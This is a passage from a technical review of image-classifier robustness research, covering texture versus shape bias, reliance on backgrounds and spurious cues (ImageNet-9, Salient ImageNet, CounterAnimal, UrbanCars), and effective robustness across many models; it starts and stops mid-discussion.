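The squares are about 75 pixels wide in the coarser grid and 37 in the finer one. A 37-pixel square can still contain a whole eye or the tip of a beak, so much of the additional structure that the finer grid breaks up is of intermediate size, such as a whole head or a wheel. The finer grid also splits small details that happen to lie on its extra cuts.

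People can use global shape, but they kept nearly all their accuracy when it was disrupted, probably because they recognised the objects from the large pieces. High accuracy after shuffling therefore shows that a viewer doesn't need the global arrangement for these pictures, but not that the viewer can't use it.

### Is texture bias ruled out?

The comparison between texture and local shape depends on how much of each cue the alterations remove. Burgert and colleagues measured texture by the variation in brightness within small windows and the amount of fine detail, and found that the bilateral filter left 52% of it. Shuffling the six-by-six grid left only 18% of the shape, measured by how well edges and brightness changes matched those of the original. ResNet-50 may have lost less accuracy under the filter than under shuffling because the filter removed less of the cue it targeted.

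The two percentages aren't on the same scale, though. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) showed that moving a picture sideways by five pixels sharply lowers the shape measure, although the object is just as recognisable. The 18% therefore exaggerates how much useful shape information shuffling destroys.

Shuffling also adds straight seams. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the seams from shuffled pictures onto the unshuffled originals. With a four-by-four grid, ResNet-50 kept 81% of its accuracy with the seams alone and 55% with shuffling. With an eight-by-eight grid, it kept 54% with the seams alone and 7% with shuffling. On these figures, the seams account for between two fifths and half of the accuracy lost to shuffling. Some of that effect is a loss of local shape, because the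 seams interrupt real contours. But a network that has trouble with artificial lines could look more dependent on local shape than it is.

Familiarity with seams may also help explain the improvement in newer CNNs. The newer ResNet-50 and both versions of ConvNeXt, which were trained with CutMix, kept 61% to 65% of their accuracy on the six-by-six grid. CutMix pastes rectangles into training images, which creates similar seams. EfficientNet, EfficientNetV2 and MobileNetV3, which were trained without it, kept 22% to 42%. However, these networks differ in many other ways, and ConvMixer kept only 44% even though it was trained with CutMix. Still, Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that similarities between training distortions and test distortions may have affected their results.

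The choice of photographs probably makes texture look less important than it is. Most were chosen because a ResNet-50 classified them very confidently, and a network is likely to be confident when several cues agree, so losing one does little harm. The 16 categories were also broad. When Burgert and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, it kept an average of 62% of its accuracy with texture suppressed and 24% with local shape disrupted. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes, but suppressing texture caused nearly twice as large a loss of accuracy as it did with 16 categories. Zebras, spiders' webs and stone walls were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

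Jiang and colleagues tried to make the alterations comparable by matching the damage they do to the differences between categories. Their method works as follows:

1. A program describes each photograph with a fixed set of measurements of its fine and coarse patterns in 21 regions.
2. Using only the unaltered photographs, it finds the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories.
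3. It calculates separability, J, as the spread between the category averages divided by the spread within the categories.
4. The damage done by an alteration is 1 − J(altered) / J(original). If J falls from 2.0 to 0.5, for example, the damage is 0.75.

In one study, researchers suppressed texture with Gaussian blur and disrupted shape by bending the image along a grid, which avoids seams. At similar levels of damage, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under bending. The researchers concluded that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

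This reversal isn't conclusive either. Blur softens the contour of an ear as well as the fur on it. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, the blur that left 35% of the texture left only 66% of the shape. Bending a picture moves contours without removing them, so a network may still recognize a bent ear by its shape.

The damage scale may exaggerate the effect of some alterations, because the program learned to separate the categories using the same 800 photographs it then scored. It used up to 512 summary measurements, so with so few photographs it could separate the categories partly by accidental details. An alteration that disturbs those details would seem very damaging even if it left the object easy to recognise. Matching the alterations by how much they reduce human accuracy would be a useful check.

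### Medical and satellite images

How much a classifier relies on a cue also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five medical and five satellite or aerial datasets, with the same basic augmentation, and compared them with ResNet-50s trained on photographs.

Removing colour greatly reduced performance on most of the medical datasets, which include tissue slides, blood cells and skin lesions. Chest X-rays were the exception because they are already greyscale. Suppressing texture moderately reduced performance on tissue slides and blood cells but had little effect on skin lesions or retinas.

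The satellite networks lost a lot of accuracy without texture on all five datasets, and a notable amount without colour. Shuffling hurt them less than it hurt the networks trained on photographs. Burgert and colleagues suggest that classes such as fields and residential areas are defined more by repeating patterns than by outlines. Pretraining on ImageNet made the satellite networks up to 20% less sensitive to the loss of texture or colour.

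The architecture was the same throughout, so a CNN's design doesn't make it rely on one particular cue. The results also support the suppression method, because the texture filter reduced performance much more where texture seems to matter most.

### Showing each cue alone

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* introduces REFINED-BIAS, a benchmark that avoids both cue conflicts and damaged photographs. It covers ten kinds of object that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses and iPods, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and cheetahs. It has 300 images of each kind, 6,000 in all.

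For the shape images, a program found the object, blurred its interior and drew the remaining contours in white on black. For the texture images, it cut patches of four sizes from inside the object, away from its edges, and rearranged them to fill the picture. The researchers then removed unclear images by hand.

A network's score for each cue is its mean reciprocal rank. Suppose a network classifies three contour drawings of hourglasses and ranks "hourglass" first, second and tenth among all its classes. Its shape score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/10) / 3, or 0.53, although its top-1 accuracy is only 33%. The texture score is calculated the same way, and shape preference is the shape score divided by the sum of the two scores.

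The researchers also asked 66 people to classify REFINED-BIAS images and another 22 to classify cue-conflict images. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture on the REFINED-BIAS images, and 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture on the cue-conflict images. The second group had a harder task because they had to name both cues in one image, but their low agreement on texture still suggests that many of those textures are ambiguous.

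The new scores change the order of the models considerably. All the networks in this table are ResNet-50s.

| Training | Cue-conflict shape bias | Shape score | Texture score | REFINED-BIAS shape preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.2% | 0.56 | 0.57 | 50% |
| Stylized and ordinary images | 36.6% | 0.73 | 0.51 | 59% |
| Shape-ResNet | 22.9% | 0.68 | 0.54 | 56% |
| Newer recipe with mixed images | 19.8% | 0.85 | 0.68 | 56% |
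| Strong adversarial training | 73.8% | 0.43 | 0.50 | 46% |

The adversarially trained network has by far the highest shape bias on cue-conflict images, but it has the lowest score for recognising isolated shapes, below even the standard network. The network with the newer recipe has the lowest shape bias and the highest scores for both cues. In this comparison, a higher shape bias therefore doesn't indicate better shape recognition.

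The standard network's 50% preference is weaker evidence that it has no texture bias. The shape and texture scores come from different objects, so they would change if the hourglasses were harder to recognise or the strawberries easier. White contours on black are also unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs, the same problem Geirhos and colleagues had with their edge drawings. Heavily augmented networks may do well partly because their training included strange images.

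The researchers validated the benchmark by checking that training methods meant to encourage shape preference do increase it. This check is reasonable, but it means the benchmark can't also provide independent evidence that those methods work.

### Rearranging the same pieces

Unlike these experiments, the one by Doshi and colleagues isolates the ability to use global arrangement. It uses visual anagrams, pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. An image generator, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, makes both pictures at once. At each step it calculates one correction that makes the first arrangement look more like a wolf and another that makes the second look more like an elephant, and it applies both.

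The 72 pairs show nine kinds of animal. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly, so random guessing succeeds on 1 pair in 81, or 1.2%. A network that relied only on which pieces were present would give the same answer for both pictures and score zero. New contours can form where the pieces meet, but BagNets, which use only small patches, scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so these contours don't help much.

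ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. A vision transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 23.6%, a difference of only five pairs. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained to match images with captions, scored 77.8%, although the two have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet. DINOv2, a transformer trained on images without labels, scored 61.1%. A transformer's design therefore lets it use global arrangement, but its training seems to determine whether it does.

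An experiment on DINOv2 supports this interpretation. The score fell sharply when Doshi and colleagues let patches in a middle layer exchange information only with others up to two patches away. It changed little when they blocked those neighbours and kept only the distant patches.

ResNet-50's low score may also reflect the style of the pictures, which look like paintings in black on grey. A network that classified 41% of the individual pictures correctly would get only about 17% of the pairs right if its errors were independent. Unfamiliar brushwork could cause many of those errors, and models trained on web images were probably trained on more paintings.

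A separate comparison gives better evidence that ResNet-50 depends on local pieces. In its final layer, two pictures of different animals made from the same pieces had more similar representations than two pictures of the same animal made from different pieces. In EVA-CLIP, another model trained with captions, the two pictures of the same animal were more similar.

Stylized training greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on the anagram score. *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) had found a similar mismatch with an odd-one-out test. Each trial contained an ImageNet photograph and two scrambled versions with the same local patterns. The image whose internal representation differed most from the other two counted as the network's choice. People scored 85.5%, the standard ResNet-50 69.4% and a ResNet-50 trained on stylized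 images only 52.6%, while guessing would give 33%.

This test is less strict than the anagrams because the two scrambled pictures both look synthetic, so a network could pick the photograph without using how the object's parts are arranged. That may be how a transformer trained to fill in hidden patches scored 93.7%, more than people did. But this weakness doesn't explain why training on stylized images lowered the score. Resisting a change of texture and using global shape are evidently different abilities.

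### Texture or local shape?

Ordinary ImageNet-trained CNNs make little use of global arrangement in both tests that isolate it, and they kept most of their accuracy when Burgert and colleagues shuffled large pieces of a photograph. Across the experiments, they just as consistently rely heavily on local evidence. Small patches are enough for a BagNet to classify an image, and shuffling smaller pieces hurts accuracy more. This pattern holds less well for newer models, especially those trained with captions or without labels.

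It is still disputed whether the local evidence is texture or local shape, and the two are hard to separate because they overlap in small areas of an image. For example, the edge of one fish scale is a contour, but a hundred scales together form a texture. Blur weakens both cues, and shuffling breaks both the contour of a giraffe's head and large surface patterns such as its patches. The results of Burgert and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues therefore support the claim that CNNs depend on local detail much better than either side's more specific claim.

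## Experiments on backgrounds and other spurious cues

An object and its background mostly occupy different pixels, unlike texture and local shape, so an experimenter can cut a photograph along the object's outline and change only the object or only the background. Another approach is to look for cues that a trained network has learned, then collect real photographs that contain the cue but not the object. Cut-and-paste images give better control, but they have rough edges that photographs lack.

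### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, grouped 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, musical instrument, primate and fish. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training and 450 test photographs for each broad class. They located each object with an outline-tracing program or ImageNet's bounding box, and made seven altered versions of the dataset. They removed bad cut-outs from the test images by hand.

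The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on a larger set of ordinary photographs of the nine classes. Random guessing would score 11.1%.

| Version | What the picture contains | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The unaltered photograph | 96.3% |
| Same-class swap | The object on a background from its own class | 89.9% |
| Random swap | The object on a background from a random class | 75.6% |
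| Next-class swap | The object on a background from one fixed wrong class | 71.2% |
| Object only | The object on black | 84.1% |
| Silhouette | The background with a black hole in the object's shape | 55.8% |
| Black box | The background with a black rectangle over the object | 34.0% |
| Background only | The background, with copies of a strip of it covering the object | 43.6% |

The random swap lowers accuracy from 96.3% to 75.6%, a loss of 20.7 points, but cutting and pasting causes part of that loss. The same-class swap involves the same editing but uses a background that still suits the object, and it lowers accuracy to 89.9%, a loss of 6.4 points. The remaining 14.3 points are the background gap, the loss from making the background uninformative.

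A ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes scored 96.2% on the originals, 82.3% after the same-class swap and 76.3% after the random swap. Its background gap is only 6.0 points of the 19.9-point total loss. If one in nine random backgrounds came from the right class by chance, the gap with completely mismatched backgrounds would be slightly larger, about 6.8 points.

Xiao and colleagues couldn't explain why this network had the smaller gap. Training on 144 narrower classes instead of nine reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more photographs of the same classes hardly changed it.

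A gap of 6 points is small next to the 56 points that ResNet-50 loses on ImageNet-R. The comparison is loose, because telling a dog from a fish depends less on the background than telling two similar classes apart. Drawings also tend to have blank rather than misleading backgrounds. In the table, a black background lowered accuracy by 12.2 points, though the editing caused some of that drop.

Backgrounds carry a lot of information. Networks trained only on pictures without the object reached roughly 40% to 50% accuracy on the original photographs. Some of the accuracy on background-only pictures may come from the size of the covered area, which indicates the size of the object. A network trained on objects against black had no backgrounds to learn from, yet it scored about 23% on these pictures.

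In the paper, 87.5% of objects had at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. One insect background caused this error for 52% of non-insect objects. But the 87.5% figure comes from a search for the worst background, so it greatly exaggerates the effect of an ordinary change of background.

Xiao and colleagues also estimated that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-9 needed the background for about 35% of the test photographs, which it classified correctly as they were but incorrectly when the same object had a random background. Editing the images inflates this figure too. The network's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 73.8% with same-class backgrounds and to 53.6% with random ones, so more than a third of the fall occurred even when the background fitted the class. Only 3% of the photographs had an original background that seemed to mislead a network otherwise able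 to recognise the object.

Training on randomly swapped backgrounds almost completely closed the gap between accuracy on the same-class swap (71.3%) and the random swap (71.5%). But accuracy on ordinary photographs was only 73.2%, compared with 86.0% after ordinary training. Some of that loss may come from training on badly cut-out images.

### Animals in front of new cameras

Wildlife cameras capture the same species against different backgrounds without any image editing. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on images from ten locations in the American Southwest and tested it on images from nine others, where its error rate more than doubled. The mix of species was similar in both groups of locations, so it is unlikely to explain the increase.

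Adding more photographs from the same cameras helped little. The classifier correctly identified 80.6% of the cropped animals at new locations when trained on a quarter of the images, and 83.4% when trained on all the images. Increasing the number of training locations from two to ten also made little difference, though a much larger number might.

New locations hurt classification more than detection. Beery and colleagues also trained a detector and counted a box as correct if it overlapped the true one sufficiently. Its mean average precision fell from 77.1 at familiar locations to 70.2 at new ones, but only from 84.8 to 84.1 when they used the most confident detection from each burst of photographs. The classifier's error rate still nearly doubled at new locations when it used its most confident answer from each burst, so difficulty finding the animals does not fully explain its errors.

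### Searching for cues inside ImageNet classes

Swapping backgrounds tests a cue that the experimenter already suspects. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, looked for unsuspected ones:

1. They took a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, because the 2,048 values in its last hidden layer often correspond to things people can recognise, such as water or a bird's head.
2. For each class, they found the five values that contributed most to the class's score on average.
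3. For each value, crowd workers looked at the five training images where it was highest, with heatmaps. A majority of five workers decided whether it responded to the object itself or to something else.
4. For each value, they collected the 65 images of the class where it was highest and used the heatmaps to mark the relevant regions.

Across 232 classes, workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious feature. The 232 classes included those that networks classify best and worst, so the proportion may differ for ImageNet as a whole. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, later extended the dataset to all 1,000 classes.

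Singla and Feizi tested an ordinary ResNet-50 by adding noise to the marked regions. Without the noise, the network classified 95.4% of their drake (male duck) images correctly. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any region of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6.

The drake is an extreme case. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some part of the object. This criterion is lenient because it can compare the most important spurious region with the least important part of the object, so a network could meet it while still relying mainly on the object.

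In 15 ImageNet classes, the top five values were all spurious. For *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) had workers outline the objects in these classes, which include skis, hockey pucks, snorkels, seat belts and the space bar of a keyboard. The researchers then removed the objects in three ways: painting them grey, covering them with a grey box, and covering them with a neighbouring piece of the picture. A DeiT vision transformer choosing among all 1,000 classes still predicted the missing object's class more than half the time.

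With the final layer retrained to choose among only the 15 classes, ResNet-50's accuracy was 94.3% on whole pictures and 67.4% with a piece of background over the object. DeiT scored 96.8% and 81.2%. The 1,000-class result is stronger evidence that the object was often unnecessary, because a keyboard without its space bar still fits "space bar" better than any of the other 14 classes.

These objects are unusually small and far from the centre. *Corner Cases* (2025) likewise reports that, in a variant of ImageNet, smaller and less central objects are associated with stronger spurious cues in the background. This makes results on ImageNet-A harder to interpret, because its objects also tend to be small. A small object gives the network less visual information, and it may also belong to a class for which the network never learned to use features of the object itself.

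Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, set a stricter test, calling a cue harmful only if it was enough to trigger the class when the object was absent. They took an adversarially trained network and split each class's score into components that capture how the class's training images differ from one another. For hummingbirds, one component responded to bird feeders, which were clearly visible in 15% of the training images. When they altered a plain grey picture to raise that component, the result showed a feeder and no bird.

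One researcher checked ten such components for each ImageNet class in about 13 hours, and a second person reviewed the ones marked spurious. They agreed that 322 components, spread over 233 classes, were spurious. Neuhaus and colleagues count 630 spurious features in 357 classes for the Salient ImageNet approach, which doesn't require a cue to trigger the class prediction on its own.

For 100 of their cues, they collected 75 real photographs each that showed the cue without the object. Networks classified graffiti as a freight car, eucalyptus as a koala, and bees on a feeder as a hummingbird. They kept only photographs that fooled at least two of four chosen classifiers, so the share that fools a network doesn't measure how often the cue would fool it in ordinary use.

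The Spurious ImageNet dataset compares photographs of a real object, such as a hummingbird, with photographs of only a spurious cue, such as a bird feeder. The score is the chance that the photograph of the real object gets the higher probability for its class, averaged over the 100 classes. A perfect network would score 1. ConvNeXt-L, a modern CNN, scored 0.80 when trained on ImageNet alone, so the photograph of the cue got the higher probability in about one comparison in five. With pretraining on ImageNet-21K, it scored 0.91. ImageNet-21K is larger and has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, which may help a network learn to distinguish a feeder from a hummingbird.

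A smaller ConvNeXt was one of the four classifiers used to select the photographs, so ConvNeXt-L's score may be unfairly low. But a vision transformer also improved with the larger collection, from 0.85 to 0.92, and none of the four was a transformer.

### The carton watermark

Watermarks can also be spurious cues. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) noticed that many ImageNet training photographs labelled "carton" have a Chinese watermark across the middle, usually naming a carton factory or its contact person. None of the 50 carton photographs in the validation set has one, and ResNet-50 classified only 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% overall.

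Li and colleagues made ImageNet-W by putting a transparent watermark on every photograph in ImageNet's validation set. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Carton accuracy also rose by 12 to 16 points in CLIP models with no extra training on ImageNet. Li and colleagues found similar watermarks on carton pictures in LAION, a public collection of web images and captions used to train some CLIP models.

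Mistaking the watermark for a carton probably explains less than half of ResNet-50's 26.7-point loss, since the average probability it gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points. The watermark also covers part of the object and adds unfamiliar lines, which could cause many other mistakes. The rise in carton accuracy is better evidence of a learned association, since covering a carton with writing should otherwise make it harder to recognise.

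### Reducing one cue and strengthening another

Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to test what happens when training discourages a network from using one of several cues. The network must tell city cars from country cars. Each picture has a car in the centre, a background such as an alley or a forest road, and another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the other object each match the type of car in 95% of the training pictures, and both are mismatched in only 0.25%.

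The table shows how many points of accuracy each network lost when one or both cues were mismatched. The middle three rows use a method that gives more weight to whichever group of training pictures has the highest loss. This method needs labels that identify the groups.

| Training | Background mismatched | Other object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
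| With background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| With object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| With both kinds of label | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

The standard network scored 97.6% on pictures like its training set, but only 28.4% when both cues were mismatched. Guessing would score 50%, so the network was usually classifying the car by its surroundings, even though the car itself was clearly visible.

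Discouraging reliance on the background more than doubled the accuracy lost when the object was mismatched, and discouraging reliance on the object doubled the accuracy lost when the background was mismatched. This is likely because reweighting makes the background less useful but leaves the hydrant or cow as an easy cue that is 95% reliable, so training does little to make the network use the car itself.

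Li and colleagues introduced Last Layer Ensemble, which trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered picture, such as one with a swapped background. Another small classifier sets how much weight each final layer gets. The method worked well here, but its designers have to know which cues to alter.

The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. When Li and colleagues retrained ResNet-50's final layer with stylized images, its accuracy drop on ImageNet-R shrank from 56.2 to 53.2 points. The watermark's boost to carton accuracy rose from 30 to 36 points, which they count as greater reliance on the watermark. But there were only 50 carton photographs, so the 6-point increase amounts to three photographs. The background gap also rose, but only from 5.2 to 5.7 points.

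The contrast was larger in a vision transformer pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images. With only its final layer retrained on ImageNet, it lost 19.8 points on ImageNet-R, compared with 50.4 for the same design trained on ImageNet alone, but its background gap was 10.4 points, compared with 5.4. Retraining the whole network reduced the background gap to 4.4 points but raised the ImageNet-R loss to 29.6. A model can therefore do well on ImageNet-R while relying heavily on backgrounds, and a few changes to the final training stage can reduce that reliance while worsening the ImageNet-R result.

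Cues don't always reinforce each other as they did in UrbanCars. When *MiMu* (2025) combined backgrounds and watermarks on ImageNet-9, performance often fell between the results for each cue alone. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that researchers had no theory of when discouraging a model from using one cue makes it rely more on another. It adds that real data contain several shortcuts, while any set of edited training images covers only some of them.

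### CounterAnimal and CLIP

Most tests of spurious cues start from ImageNet, so they may miss cues that CLIP learned from web images. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built the CounterAnimal dataset to look for such cues. They downloaded recent iNaturalist photographs of ImageNet animals, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They kept a class only if a single CLIP model's accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds, and then compared the class's best background with its worst. The dataset has 45 classes, with 7,174 photographs on the easier backgrounds and 5,926 on the harder ones.

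The model used for selection recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. The table shows the overall results for this and some other CLIP models. ViT-B is a smaller vision transformer than ViT-L, and the number after the slash is the width of each image patch in pixels.

| Image network and training data | Easier backgrounds | Harder backgrounds | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
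| ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (used for selection) | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI's data | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |

Larger networks had smaller drops. Training on five times as much LAION data made little difference, but training on DataComp, a more carefully filtered collection, reduced the drop a lot. Networks trained on ImageNet also had smaller drops than CLIP models, and Wang and colleagues describe them as more robust to these cues.

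As with ImageNet-A, the selection distorts that comparison, here to CLIP's disadvantage, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. On ImageNet-9, whose backgrounds come from ImageNet, the order reverses. Li and colleagues measured a background gap of 3.7 points for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 CLIP model and 6.5 for a similar transformer trained on ImageNet. Each kind of model seems to do worse on backgrounds resembling those it learned from, which doesn't mean that either relies more on backgrounds in general.

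The background also probably doesn't cause the whole drop. The model used for selection correctly classified 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% of those in trees. But vultures against the sky are usually flying with their wings spread, while those in trees are perched, so the two groups also differ in pose. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues that changes in viewpoint and size, and confusions between similar species, explain much of what CounterAnimal attributes to backgrounds.

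An experiment that isolated the animals supports this objection. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) applied OCCAM, a method meant to remove the influence of the background, to two strong CLIP models. The drops stayed at about 10 and 6 points with or without OCCAM, and the paper concludes that backgrounds can't be the only cause of the drops for these models.

Images of birds pasted onto different backgrounds give clearer evidence that CLIP uses backgrounds at all. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), an OpenAI CLIP model recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land. It recognised 99.1% of land birds on land and 90.5% on water. Pose and species can't explain these differences, because the same birds appeared on both backgrounds.

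CLIP also has weaknesses that a background test would miss. *From What to How* (2025) tested it on spurious cues, including 50 from Neuhaus and colleagues. CLIP was more robust to these cues than linear classifiers were, but it did worse with writing in images and with ambiguous class names, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine.

### Models that answer questions about images

Vision-language models of this kind show similar effects. *SpurLens* (2025) used GPT-4 to propose 32 possible cues for each of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, then measured how much better a model recognised the object when a cue was present. The largest gaps for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, included 17.3 points for alligators with water, 14.0 for great white sharks with other fish, and 5.3 for tench with reeds.

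Reporting only the largest of many gaps exaggerates the typical effect, because some gaps will be large by chance. The photographs also differ in ways other than the cue. An alligator in water may be easier to recognise because of its pose, or harder because half of it is submerged.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) provides a benchmark for a wider range of spurious cues that arise without a deliberately skewed training set. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a model reports an object that isn't there because the scene usually contains one. This resembles the hummingbird feeder example, except that the model can describe the picture freely instead of choosing from 1,000 classes.

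*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that recognition declines steadily with semantic distance, roughly how unrelated an object and its setting are in meaning. As a control, the researchers pasted each object onto black, white and random-noise backgrounds. This helps separate the effect of an unhelpful background from that of a misleading one, though a cut-out on plain white is itself an unusual picture.

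### When the background is a legitimate cue

A good classifier shouldn't always ignore the background. In the example of cows and camels, grass appears behind 95% of cows and 5% of camels, so it is 19 times as common behind cows. Suppose a blurred outline makes "camel" three times as likely as "cow". If the animals are equally common and the two cues are independent, the odds are 19 to 3 in favour of a cow, a probability of 86%. A classifier that ignored the grass would be wrong more often on such pictures. The calculation fails only where the ratio for grass is different, for example on a farm that keeps camels on grass.

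A background is a reasonable cue when its link with the class still holds and the network gives it no more weight than that link justifies. A network that labels visible bees "hummingbird" because they are on a feeder gives the background too much weight. Labeling an empty feeder "hummingbird" is more defensible, because ImageNet has no class for feeders and top-1 scoring doesn't allow a network to decline to answer, but the network shouldn't be confident in that label.

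Moayeri and colleagues found that the standard central crop can remove the object from a Hard ImageNet image entirely. If the crop removes a puck, the ice and hockey sticks that remain are good evidence that the label is "hockey puck". Neuhaus and colleagues subtracted the contributions of their 322 cues from a network's class scores. The network's Spurious ImageNet score rose from 0.63 to 0.76, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. They attribute part of the fall to photographs labelled "puck" or "balance beam" in which the crop had removed the object.

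People use context too, especially when an object is blurred. Xiao and colleagues suggest that networks depend on it more than people do, because people can recognise the object itself in most ImageNet photographs. That is plausible, but they didn't test people on the swapped backgrounds. A person who saw each picture for a fraction of a second might also have a background gap of a few points, so it is hard to judge how excessive ResNet-50's 6-point gap is.

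## Comparisons across many models

If ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A all measured one general ability, a training method that raised accuracy on one of them would usually raise it on the others. Researchers have checked this by testing hundreds of published classifiers on the same images. The main difficulty is that classifiers that do better on ordinary photographs tend to do better on everything else too, so almost any two test sets look related until researchers control for accuracy on ordinary photographs.

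### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to do this. They ask whether a model's accuracy on a shifted test set is higher than its accuracy on ordinary photographs would lead one to expect. The calculation works as follows:

1. They take 78 standard models, which trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and without any method meant to improve robustness.
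2. For each model, they measure accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on the shifted set. If the shifted set has only 200 classes, they use ordinary photographs of the same 200.
3. They convert each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). This stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts as a bigger step than a rise from 50% to 55%.
4. They fit a straight line through the 78 points. Converted back to percentages, the line gives β(x), the expected accuracy on the shifted set for a model with ordinary accuracy x.

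A model's effective robustness is then

ρ = accuracy on the shifted set − β(accuracy on ordinary photographs).

Suppose the line predicts a score of 40% for a model with an ordinary accuracy of 75%, and 47% for a model with 80%. If both models score 46%, the effective robustness is 6 points for the first and −1 point for the second.

A training method can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both ordinary photographs and the shifted set. Suppose a model on the line has 77% accuracy on ordinary photographs and 43% on the shifted set, and a new training method lowers these to 60% and 30%. The line predicts only 25% on the shifted set for a model with 60% ordinary accuracy, so effective robustness has risen from 0 to 5 points, even though the model lost 13 points on the shifted set. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy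 on the shifted set that the method produces. A useful method should raise both. Adversarial training in the first ImageNet-R experiments lowered accuracy on renditions, so its relative robustness was negative.

### Results for 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, including 86 that used a robustness method and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet. One of their shifted test sets was ImageNetV2, which other researchers built by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure. A line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNetV2 accuracy fits the standard models almost perfectly, and hardly any robustness method moved a model off it. Some models trained on more data were above the line, but only by about 1 to 2 percentage points, and a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was slightly below it.

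Models deviated much further from the line on ImageNet-R. The best model trained on extra data had an effective robustness of 29.1 points, but this benefit was also uneven, as several ResNets trained on ImageNet-21K or on YFCC, a collection of 100 million images, were close to the line or below it. Among models without extra data, an adversarially trained network with added denoising layers had the highest effective robustness, at 22.7 points, and a relative robustness of 5.7. In the same group, a network trained with AdvProp had the highest raw accuracy, at 57.8%, but an effective robustness of only 7.5 points.

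Taori and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet-Sketch. Some of that similarity is built in, because ImageNet-R includes drawings from ImageNet-Sketch.

Taori and colleagues had to fit two lines, meeting at ResNet-50, to relate models' accuracy on ImageNet-A to their accuracy on ordinary photographs. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs scored close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, the accuracy expected from random guessing among 200 classes. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each additional percentage point on ordinary photographs came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A.

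The filtering explains this bend. Suppose 1,000 photographs have the same order of difficulty for every model. ResNet-50 classifies the easiest 900 correctly, so the filtered set contains the hardest 100. A model that classifies the easiest 850 correctly scores 0% on the filtered set, one that classifies 920 scores 20%, and one that classifies 950 scores 50%. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each additional percentage point on the full collection adds 10 points on the filtered set. In practice, the order of difficulty differs somewhat between models, which is why weaker ones get a few ImageNet-A photographs right.

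Rapid progress on a filtered set is therefore weaker evidence of a breakthrough than it looks. Taori and colleagues cite a similar case in language research. When researchers published Swag, an adversarially filtered test of common sense, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, a new model called BERT scored 86%.

### The dispute over augmentation

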